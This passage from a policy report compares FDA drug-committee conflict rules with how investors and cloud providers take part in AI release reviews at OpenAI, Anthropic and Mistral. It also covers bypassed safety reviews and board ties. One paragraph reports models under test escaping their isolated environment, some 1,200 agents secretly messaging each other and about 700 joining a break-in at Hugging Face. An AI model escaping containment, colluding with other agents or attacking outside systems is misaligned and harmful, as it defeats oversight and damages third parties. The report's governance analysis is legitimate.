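The search took about five hours per replacement. Persuading people to serve and screening their finances again for each new topic would then take more effort. That burden is real, but small compared with the consequences of a poor decision on a widely used drug. The FDA also had an interest in the answer, since it paid for the report, searched for the disclosures and helped write the section that interpreted them.

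### Recruitment after the 2007 cap

Congress's 2007 cap on waivers tested these predictions. Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told a House committee in July 2011 that the agency had trouble recruiting qualified people and had sometimes postponed meetings because nominees were disqualified by their finances.

The Project On Government Oversight (2011), a watchdog group, disputed this in a letter to the FDA's commissioner. The agency was granting waivers to fewer than 5% of participants, although the cap allowed about 13%. The vacancy rate on its committees had fallen from 33% in 2009 to 23% in 2011. The group also cited a survey of 2,914 academic researchers, almost half of whom had no relationship with industry. About a third of those without ties were full professors, which is roughly one in six of everyone surveyed.

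Neither side's evidence is decisive. Almost a quarter of the seats (23%) were still empty. Without a figure for 2006, nobody can tell from these numbers whether the act caused the vacancies, and the decline from 2009 could mean that recruiters were adapting to the rules. The agency's recruiting methods may also have contributed to the difficulty. GAO reported in 2008 that FDA officials considered word of mouth their most effective method, although it produced few names. It also found that wider outreach might have eased the problem.

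The 2010 cap was 85% of the 2007 waiver rate, so the 2007 rate must have been about 15%. The rate fell to under 5% in about three years, much further than the law required. The FDA's own $50,000 limit, or staff reluctance to request waivers, probably reduced waivers more than the cap did. Waivers stayed rare after Congress removed the cap in 2012. GAO's recent counts for the non-opioid drug committees total 51 waivers for 2,566 invitations, or 2%.

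Supporters of strict rules can answer warnings about lost expertise by pointing out that waivers fell steeply and nobody has proved that the advice got worse. Some evidence supports them. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's agreement with its drug committees was broadly stable from 2010 to 2021. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, but the cap on waivers probably did not cause the decline, which began after the cap ended.

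But agreement with the FDA is a poor measure of good advice, because a less expert committee may defer to the agency's reviewers. Cooper and Golec measured expertise directly and found it dropped sharply after the act. The FDA also seems to rely more on temporary members than it used to. They made up 42% of participants at the 2004 and 2006 meetings that GAO reviewed, and 50% at the 2017–2021 drug meetings that Chaudhry and colleagues studied. The two samples cover different parts of the agency, so the trend is uncertain.

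The choice of replacement can matter as much as the exclusion itself. Chaudhry and colleagues compared the votes of temporary and permanent members at 88 meetings. At 18 of them, the FDA's action matched the recommendation of only one group. When temporary members' recommendations differed from the FDA's action, they favoured allowing the drug on the market in nine of 11 cases, compared with ten of 17 for permanent members. Small groups will often disagree by chance, but an agency that replaces a conflicted permanent member with a temporary one could get a vote more favourable to the drug.

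A better test would compare how many of the drugs that committees endorsed before and after 2007 later needed a serious warning or withdrawal. Until someone does this, "no proven harm" means mainly that nobody has checked the right outcomes.

### When the trade is worth making

Excluding an expert with a tie removes a bias but may also remove knowledge. Suppose that without the tie, the expert's chance of voting correctly would be higher than the substitute's by *e*, and that the tie raises the expert's chance of voting yes by *d*. On a drug that should be rejected, the tie makes the expert less likely to vote correctly, so the substitute does better only if *d* is larger than *e*. On a drug that should be approved, the tie makes the expert more likely to vote correctly, so the substitute does worse by *d + e*.

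If good and bad drugs come before the committee equally often, exclusion reduces expected harm only when a wrong yes vote does more than (*d + e*)/(*d − e*) times the harm of a wrong no vote. With *d* at nine points, a wrong yes must be more than twice as harmful if *e* is three points, and more than five times as harmful if *e* is six. If *e*, the expert's advantage, is nine points or more, exclusion never reduces expected harm at that value of *d*.

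The case for excluding members with ties is therefore strongest when their replacements would be nearly as good, that kind of tie has a large effect on votes, and a mistaken approval would be much worse than a mistaken delay. Gains in public trust can also justify exclusion, even when the votes would be no better.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (2025), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, Kennedy presented the move as a way to avoid conflicts of interest and cited a crisis of public trust in health agencies and drug companies. In its announcement, the department also spoke of restoring trust (HHS, 2025).

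Another reason for the dismissals was that the Trump administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to choose a majority of the members. The department noted that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, 13 of them in 2024, according to ABC7 New York's *RFK Jr. says he is removing all 17 members*.

Kennedy had told senators that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts, citing a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, checked the claim against disclosures from 99 voting meetings between 2000 and 2024. The average share of voting attendees who reported a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. Between 2016 and 2024 it averaged 6.2%, mostly because of research funding. Consulting accounted for 0.1% and shares, royalties or ownership for 0.6%.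 On the FDA's own vaccine committee, the rate was below 4% from 2010 onward.

Kennedy's argument has some support. Conflicts were common 25 years ago, and between 2000 and 2007 an average of 27.8% of attendees reported one, while only 0.3% recused themselves. The figures also depend on members' own disclosures. But they may overstate the current problem, because the CDC's records include past relationships that no longer required recusal. Lurie, who has campaigned for stricter conflict rules for two decades, said Kennedy was right that conflicts matter but wrong that they were present "at substantial levels", according to the USC Schaeffer Center.

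The dismissed members had even fewer ties. Think Global Health, an online magazine, reported that only one of the 17 had disclosed a potential conflict. She was a children's infectious disease doctor who had run vaccine trials and recused herself from decisions on the vaccines involved. Excluding one member could have changed a majority only when the margin was one vote, and her recusal had already ruled that out. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* pointed out that the department's statement described no conflicts among the sitting members. A conflict rule would have justified recusing individuals from particular votes, but not replacing the whole panel.

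Medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued. In March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy concluded that Kennedy had broken the law requiring balanced advisory committees and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the new committee's votes, including one that weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B.

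The administration appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order kept the committee from meeting because the court might block any new members too. The chief judge of the appeals court questioned whether Murphy had explained the legal basis for the block. The medical groups' lawyer said the block protected public health. The committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

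## How investors and cloud providers take part in AI release reviews

AI companies review their models in private, so most of what outsiders know about a commercial partner's role comes from company statements, leaks and one lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning its charitable purpose, and also named Microsoft as a defendant. At the trial in California in spring 2026, former staff and directors testified about safety reviews that OpenAI and Microsoft had described only in outline.

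### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed $13 billion by 2023. It rented OpenAI the computers for training OpenAI's models and built those models into Microsoft products. It also helped decide whether the models were safe to release, through a Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI. In a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the board's processes dated to 2021 and that it had seen the need for a thorough review well before any law required one.

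Microsoft and OpenAI first agreed on thresholds for model capabilities. A model that crossed one had to go to the board before its first release and before either company used it in another product. Teams then prepared papers on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience building models. The papers covered attempts to break the model's safeguards and, where the teams thought it appropriate, outside evaluations. By late 2023 the board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March.

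At an FDA meeting, members read one paper from the sponsor and another from agency scientists, who earn nothing if the drug is approved. The joint board's papers came from two companies that both stood to profit from the release. Their staff may have written honestly about the risks, but no one without a financial stake was responsible for deciding what to include.

After the joint review, Microsoft ran its own review of each product that used the model, checking the extra safeguards it had added. This is much easier to justify, because a company that puts a model into its search engine should be responsible for the result, and it can do that without a seat at OpenAI. The second review's weakness was that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, co-chaired the council that settled the company's hardest questions about responsible AI and had also done more than anyone else at Microsoft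 to bring about the partnership with OpenAI.

Neither company appears to have published the joint board's members, voting rule or minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's delegates could block a release, approve one over OpenAI's objections, or only comment. The companies also have not said publicly whether the board still meets. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 assigns the judgement of a model's risks to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and describes no role for Microsoft. The board may have lapsed by then, or it may continue under an unpublished contract.

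### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, without their knowledge, before the joint board had reviewed it. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review by accident. According to a *New Yorker* passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took Tasha McCauley, a director, aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the missed review was "kind of completely ignored".

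When the *New York Times* reported the test in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. The company then corrected itself and confirmed that Bing had run a small trial with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for more advanced AI, testified about the test in 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents while the technology was still weak. But under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own AI company.

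Thezvi thinks the test did lasting damage by helping to put "Sydney", the erratic personality of Bing's early chatbot, into later models' training data. That seems overstated, because most public writing about Sydney followed the chatbot's launch in February 2023, and the India test can explain only a little of it. Campbell's argument about precedent is stronger because it does not depend on this model having hurt anyone.

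The India test also shows the limits of any rule about who may vote. Microsoft had a copy of the model on its own servers and millions of customers to show it to, so it could skip the vote instead of having to outvote or persuade OpenAI's safety staff. It could have run the test just as easily if a rule had removed its delegates from the board. A technical lock might have stopped it, such as a key held by OpenAI that the model needed to run for the public. A contract with a large enough penalty might also have worked.

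### The dispute over a later model

The other incident concerns a claim by Altman, not an action by Microsoft. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, according to trial coverage on Techyes (2026).

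Murati described her criticism as "completely management related", not as a dispute about safety. In testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said the problem was that Altman told different people different things. She had also supported his return after the board dismissed him in November 2023. She was not trying to prove that OpenAI was reckless, which makes her more credible on the narrow point of what Altman told her. Her testimony does not establish that the model was released without review.

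Altman answered in general terms in court, testifying that he disagreed with evidence portraying him as dishonest and believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and the verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati about a safety review.

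Some coverage has confused the two incidents. The Next Web reported that McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed legal clearance to launch GPT-4 Turbo in India. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, about a year after the India test, so the launch and the test cannot be the same event.

| | Test in India | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| When | 2022 | 2023, if the model was GPT-4 Turbo |
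| Who is said to have gone around the board | Microsoft | OpenAI's chief executive |
| What happened | Users received a model before the board had reviewed it | Altman allegedly told a colleague that no review was necessary |
| Response | Microsoft confirmed the test after first denying it | Altman rejected testimony depicting him as dishonest |

The partner pushed to skip the review in one case, and the developer did in the other, if Murati is right. OpenAI had at least as much to gain from an early release as Microsoft did. Excluding commercial partners from a review body does not address the developer's own interests, and the developer usually has more say.

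### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. CIO Dive reported that four directors led it, including chief executive Sam Altman, and that several senior staff also sat on it, including the head of security and the chief scientist. Altman was therefore helping to review safety decisions he was responsible for.

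Four months later the company removed its executives and staff from the committee. It kept two of the original directors, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. The other two members were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. OpenAI called the committee independent, and the company's leaders regularly briefed it on major releases. Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned the label, since every member also sat on the board that supervised the business. Directors' independence depends mostly on what else they do and what they own, and the move to an all-director committee changed this less than it appeared to.

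OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 moved its Safety and Security Committee to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. No commercial partner has a seat on the committee, and its chair may sit only on the Foundation's board, though he can observe the company's board meetings. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security decisions, and it can require safeguards or halt a release.

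Kolter testified during the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes the transcript. He said that on other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that waiting for it had delayed a model. He also said that nobody at the company had resisted.

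This is the best available evidence that a board committee can slow a frontier AI company down, but it is limited. Kolter did not identify the models, at least in the passages the campaign quotes, and OpenAI has not published how long the delays lasted or what changed during them. The company had released well over a dozen models since the committee gained its powers, so formal delays were rare. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays burdened them little. Managers could easily accept a two-week wait for extra test results, but a six-month halt while a competitor released first would test the committee's power much more.

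The committee's main handicap is a lack of independent information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support their oversight, although it has hired people to make charitable grants. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. The committee depends on the company's staff to identify safety concerns. Neither the contract that defines the committee's right of approval nor OpenAI's interpretation of which decisions count as "safety and security" is public.

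In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. There had been warning signs for two months. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. The models had not been released, so the power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack. The committee's remit also covers the company's safety processes, but it could have used that power only if someone had brought the problem to it.

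### The directors' commercial ties

Microsoft has no seat on the Foundation's board, but some directors have ties to other companies that do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain listed ten directors in September 2026 and counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six also sit on the company's board.

| Director | Tie listed by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
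| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund |
| David Vélez | Runs the bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

The count gives equal weight to very different interests. A large bank spends a tiny part of its budget on AI, and a delayed model would hardly affect its results. Sierra's whole business is selling chatbots, so its chief executive has much more to gain from better models. Ogunlesi is connected to a cloud provider because Microsoft is a partner in the same data centre fund. Altman's outside investments matter less than his role running the company.

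D'Angelo is the only one of the six whom OpenAI kept on the safety committee in September 2024. Poe offers chatbots from several developers and earns money from subscriptions. A new OpenAI model might attract subscribers, but if it were delayed, many would use a competitor's model on Poe instead. D'Angelo also voted to dismiss Altman as a director in November 2023, an unlikely choice for someone whose first concern was protecting his company's supply of models. The public should know the size of his commercial interest, but nothing on record suggests that it has affected the committee's decisions.

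The other three members OpenAI named that September, Kolter, Nakasone and Seligman, are not among the six. If the committee has changed only by one addition, most of its members have no commercial tie on the campaign's list. The campaign made the list to argue that OpenAI's board is too entangled with its business, so it would have had good reason to include any tie it considered serious.

Most of OpenAI's rules on these ties are not public. The restructuring agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the board decide whether a business relationship compromises a director's independence. OpenAI has not published its conflict of interest policy or said which directors it considers independent. Outsiders cannot find out, for example, whether D'Angelo has ever recused himself from a discussion or been asked to.

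The Foundation also has a financial interest. It held 26% of OpenAI when the restructuring closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If investors received new shares for all of that money, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. If the safety committee halted a release and the company's value then dropped by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.9 billion, almost twice the $1 billion it said in March it would spend on charitable work over the next year.

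Committee members would not lose that money personally, and the restructuring agreements require the company's directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But the Foundation's directors also want to cure diseases and help workers who lose their jobs to AI, and a lower share price means less money for both. Moving the committee into the nonprofit replaced the private profit motive with an institutional one, and a committee member could sincerely believe that an early release served the public, partly because of what the Foundation could do with the proceeds.

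### Paul Christiano's appointment and recusal

Paul Christiano, who joined the safety committee in September 2026, also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

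He is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, and Not For Private Gain complained in its September report that OpenAI had not yet found one. Christiano appears to fill that position. His arrival also gives the committee a second member who can examine technical evidence himself, which matters because the committee relies on the company's briefings.

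Christiano kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that evaluates advanced models. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He might otherwise help the government test the products of a company he helps to oversee, or those of its competitors. The recusal does not limit his work on OpenAI's committee, so he can review every OpenAI release.

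The recusal sensibly covers OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI. If he evaluated Google's models, he could still affect how OpenAI compared with its rivals, and he might see their confidential results. But the government loses one of its most experienced people for the work he knows best.

### Microsoft's influence outside the review

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Microsoft's executives quickly considered ways to get him back, including using the billions of dollars the company had pledged but not yet paid, and hiring Altman and his colleagues. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat credible. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove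 him left the board.

Microsoft had this influence because it was the main source of money and computing power and could employ everyone who walked out, not because it had any formal right. A review body that blocked an important release might face the same kind of pressure from a partner with no seat on it.

Microsoft then became a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings and see confidential papers. It gave up the observer seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership. Microsoft wrote that the seat had given it insight into the board's work without compromising OpenAI's independence, and that the seat was no longer necessary because the new board had made good progress. OpenAI said it would have no more observers and would instead brief its main partners and investors regularly.

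Nadella also had a say in who joined the board. He acknowledged in court that he had opposed one candidate, the former Google executive Diane Greene, because of her ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. His reason was commercial rivalry, not safety. But the board chooses its safety committee, so a partner that can discourage board candidates has some influence over who reviews releases, even if it never attends a review.

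A contract can also affect safety without mentioning releases. OpenAI's founding charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start helping, any responsible project that comes close to building highly capable AI first. According to the *New Yorker* account that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, found during the 2019 negotiations that the draft deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He considered this a betrayal of most of the charter. His account calls for some caution because he now runs Anthropic, a competitor, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says he does not remember the argument. But if the clause was as Amodei described it, Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI from keeping its promise by merging with such a project.

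At the trial, Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft's approval rights had given it effective control over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. In its defence, Microsoft said it had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurances that the partnership would not violate anyone else's rights, GeekWire reported. The case concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, but a right to approve such changes gives a partner another way to shape the bodies that carry out reviews.

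Microsoft has a large financial stake in OpenAI. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, then worth around $135 billion. The March 2026 fundraising would have reduced that stake to about 23%, worth nearly $200 billion, if OpenAI issued new shares for all the money and Microsoft bought none of them.

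Microsoft's cloud contract with OpenAI has become larger but less exclusive. In 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. In April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft still receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, up to a cap. It also owns a stake in Anthropic, after agreeing in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. Microsoft can now earn money from a release by either developer, which was not true when the joint board began its work in 2021.

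In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft called for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release, along with assessments by qualified independent organisations. A testing requirement would also apply to Microsoft's competitors and might slow those with fewer staff to deal with regulators. Still, Microsoft has the longest experience of reviewing a partner's models, and it does not want company reviews to be the only safeguard.

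### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year earlier, the commission had ordered all five companies to provide information about the partnerships.

The staff found that the cloud providers received large stakes and rights to share in the developers' revenue, along with consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied by deal. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, so an investor that puts in $4 billion gets much of it back as sales while keeping its shares.

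The FTC's staff worried that the partnerships could harm competition by making it harder for other developers to obtain computing power and skilled engineers, raising the cost of switching providers, and giving the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. The last concern applies to release reviews, because anyone on a review body learns what an unreleased model can do, where its safeguards are weak and when it is likely to come out. Google, which makes competing models, would find this information about an Anthropic model very useful.

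A partner that also competes with the developer may even prefer a delayed release. Google earns money when Anthropic's models sell, but it may earn more if customers choose Google's own models, and the balance could change with each release. Neither company can predict years ahead whether Google's delegate would be too eager to approve a model or too eager to find fault with it.

### Anthropic and Mistral

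Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Court filings reported by the *New York Times* showed that Google owned 14% of the company in early 2025 but had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, and Google up to $40 billion more. Anthropic trains and runs its models on both companies' computers, and both resell the models to their cloud customers.

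Neither investors nor cloud providers have a published role in Anthropic's release reviews. Under the version of its safety policy that took effect in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive and a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had adequate safeguards, and reported their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust is a small group of people who own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. It exists to give weight to the public interest when this conflicts with profit.

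Stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement if a large enough majority votes for it. This would be a serious weakness if Amazon and Google could vote, but an Anthropic lawyer, Brian Israel, told *Time* in 2024 that neither company owned voting shares, so their stakes would not count towards that majority. The arrangement keeps the two largest commercial partners out of both the review and decisions about its rules.

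Other investors are represented on Anthropic's board, which Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined in 2023. Venture capital firms, like cloud providers, gain when Anthropic's valuation rises. Anthropic's structure is stricter about cloud providers, the partners that people worry about most, than about ordinary investors. Yet ordinary investors may want a quick release more single-mindedly, because they have no competing products to protect.

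The French AI developer Mistral has given an investor an advisory role. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of Mistral. ASML's chief financial officer joined Mistral's strategic committee, which advises Mistral on its future strategy and technology.

| Partner and developer | Stake or investment | Seat at the developer |
|---|---|---|
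| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | Joint safety board from 2021, current status not public. Board observer from late 2023 to July 2024 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion by the end of 2024, up to $25 billion more agreed in April 2026 | None, nonvoting shares |
| Google and Anthropic | 14% in early 2025, up to $40 billion more agreed in April 2026 | None, nonvoting shares |
| ASML and Mistral | About 11% in September 2025 | Place on an advisory strategic committee |

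ASML sells neither cloud services nor AI models, and Mistral has not described its strategic committee as reviewing releases. But a committee that advises on technology could easily end up discussing when to release a model. That advice would matter more at Mistral than at OpenAI or Anthropic, because Mistral lets anyone download many of its models, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

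## Applying the drug committee rules to investor and cloud-provider seats

Suppose an employee of a cloud provider wanted to vote on an FDA committee reviewing a product that the provider sold. The agency could refuse without a study of how such members vote, because Section 208 counts an employer's financial interest as the employee's own. The employee would therefore have a conflict whenever the committee reviewed one of the provider's products. The employee might not qualify for the nonvoting industry seat either, because the 1997 act calls for a representative whom the matter does not directly affect. AI developers do not have to follow these rules, and whether they should copy them depends on how well the evidence from drug committees applies to a commercial partner's delegate.

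### Drug experts and partners' delegates

The members in the vote studies had personal ties, most of them small. A delegate's personal stake can be even smaller. Suppose a Microsoft delegate owned $1 million of Microsoft shares in October 2025, and a delayed release would have cut OpenAI's value by 1%. Microsoft would have lost about $1.35 billion, roughly 0.03% of its market value, and the delegate would have lost about $340.

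The pressure on the delegate comes through their job instead. Their manager cares about the $1.35 billion, may tell them how to vote, and can send someone else next time. A drug company can stop paying a committee member but cannot replace them with someone more agreeable.

The voting figures therefore do not transfer directly. Experts with an exclusive tie to the sponsor were about nine percentage points more likely to vote yes. A delegate instructed to vote yes will do so every time, while a safety engineer whose employer does not interfere may have almost no bias. Outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of delegate a partner has sent, and the partner can change its instructions without disclosing it.

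The advice also goes to different people. An FDA committee advises an agency that sells nothing, employs its own reviewers and has decided against its committees' advice about a fifth of the time. A developer's review body advises managers who want to sell the model, so they are unlikely to discount a vote that leans towards release. However, a partner's vote changes little on a body that approves nearly everything, so a partner's seat does most harm at a developer whose own reviewers are willing to vote against release.

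Unlike a cancer specialist who votes for a drug, a cloud provider may sell what it reviews, putting the model into its own products within days. This gives it another reason to want the release, but also a reason to be careful, since its customers will be the first to complain about any problems.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has a conflict with no close parallel in drug regulation. In November 2026 investors were reportedly valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If the foundation still owns about 22% of the company, its stake is worth roughly $275 billion. It is as if the FDA owned more than a fifth of AstraZeneca and sold the shares to fund its public health work.

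Recusal cannot fix this conflict because the financial interest belongs to the Foundation itself, so every member would have to step aside. The Foundation could sell its shares, but that might weaken its control over the company, and that control is the point of having a nonprofit in charge. It could also ask people outside the Foundation to make the decisions about the most dangerous models.

### Partners that back several developers

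Pham-Kanter concluded from the contrast between exclusive and mixed ties that policymakers should treat different kinds of financial ties differently. Applying that to AI might mean barring a partner with a stake in one developer but admitting a partner with stakes in several.

Most of the largest partners would then qualify. Microsoft has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, also took part in OpenAI's $122 billion fundraising in March 2026, as Deutscher reports. The statistical contrast between the two groups of drug experts is weak, and it may not apply to these companies.

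Two drugs for the same disease compete for a limited number of patients, so an expert with ties to both makers is helping one client at the other's expense when voting yes. AI developers compete as well, but a new model can also bring in customers who were not using AI before. Suppose a partner owns a share *a* of developer A and a share *b* of developer B. Releasing A's model adds *G* to A's value and takes *L* from B's, and the partner earns *C* from hosting or reselling the model. The partner gains from the release if

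*aG + C > bL*

Suppose a partner owns 20% of A and 10% of B, and a release raises A's value by $10 billion and lowers B's by $4 billion. The partner gains $2 billion on its A shares and loses $0.4 billion on its B shares, so it is $1.6 billion better off before any hosting revenue. Even with equal stakes, the gain and loss cancel only if B loses as much value as A gains.

Recent sales suggest that the gains are larger than the losses. Deutscher reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, while OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 77%. Anthropic may have taken some customers from OpenAI, but a partner with shares in both would have done well from each.

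A partner with stakes in several developers is therefore fairly neutral about which one wins, but it may care a great deal about how fast models come out. If a review body holds developer A's model for six more weeks of tests, someone will ask why developer B's model should not wait too, and if it does, the partner loses money on both delays.

A reasonable counterargument is that stakes in several developers should make a partner more careful about disasters that would hurt AI companies. If an AI accident led governments to restrict the whole industry, such a partner would lose more than one with a single stake, whose developer might escape the blame. But that caution would not protect people whose losses never affect a share price.

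### Testing the size of Microsoft's stake

When the FDA granted its January 2025 waiver, it noted that the member's shares in two competitors made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. The calculations below apply that percentage to Microsoft only as an illustration, because the FDA was considering one person's investments, not a company's market value.

In October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion. Capital Brief reported that news of the restructuring had pushed Microsoft's market value to $4 trillion, so the stake was about 3.4% of that value, below 5%.

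By May 2026 the answer had changed. Parameter (2026), an investment news site, valued the stake at $228.3 billion, assuming Microsoft still owned 26.79% of OpenAI and OpenAI was worth $852 billion. Microsoft itself was worth about $3.03 trillion, based on a share price near $408 and the roughly 7.43 billion shares listed in its quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2026). The stake was then 7.5% of Microsoft's value. If OpenAI's March fundraising had diluted Microsoft to about 23%, the figure would be 6.5%. Microsoft bought some of the new shares, so the true figure is probably in between.

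| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | $135 billion | $197 billion to $228 billion |
| Microsoft's market value | $4 trillion | $3.03 trillion |
| Stake as a share of Microsoft's value | 3.4% | 6.5% to 7.5% |

A 5% limit would have admitted Microsoft's delegate in October and excluded the same person in May, partly because the stake grew and partly because Microsoft's shares fell. If Microsoft had still been worth $4 trillion in May, the stake would have been between 4.9% and 5.7% of its value, and the delegate might have kept the seat. Microsoft's share price has little to do with whether its delegate can judge a model fairly.

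The October result is the more misleading of the two. A company that stood to lose $1.35 billion for each 1% fall in OpenAI's value would have passed a test designed to identify trivial interests, only because the company was so large. The test also counts only shares, so it leaves out the $250 billion of cloud services that OpenAI had just committed to buy. That sum is larger than the stake, though it is spread over years and not all of it is profit. Accounting figures can mislead in the opposite direction. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* reported that Microsoft took a $3.1 billion hit from its OpenAI investment in the results it published that week, so anyone judging by quarterly profit would have seen the tie as a burden.

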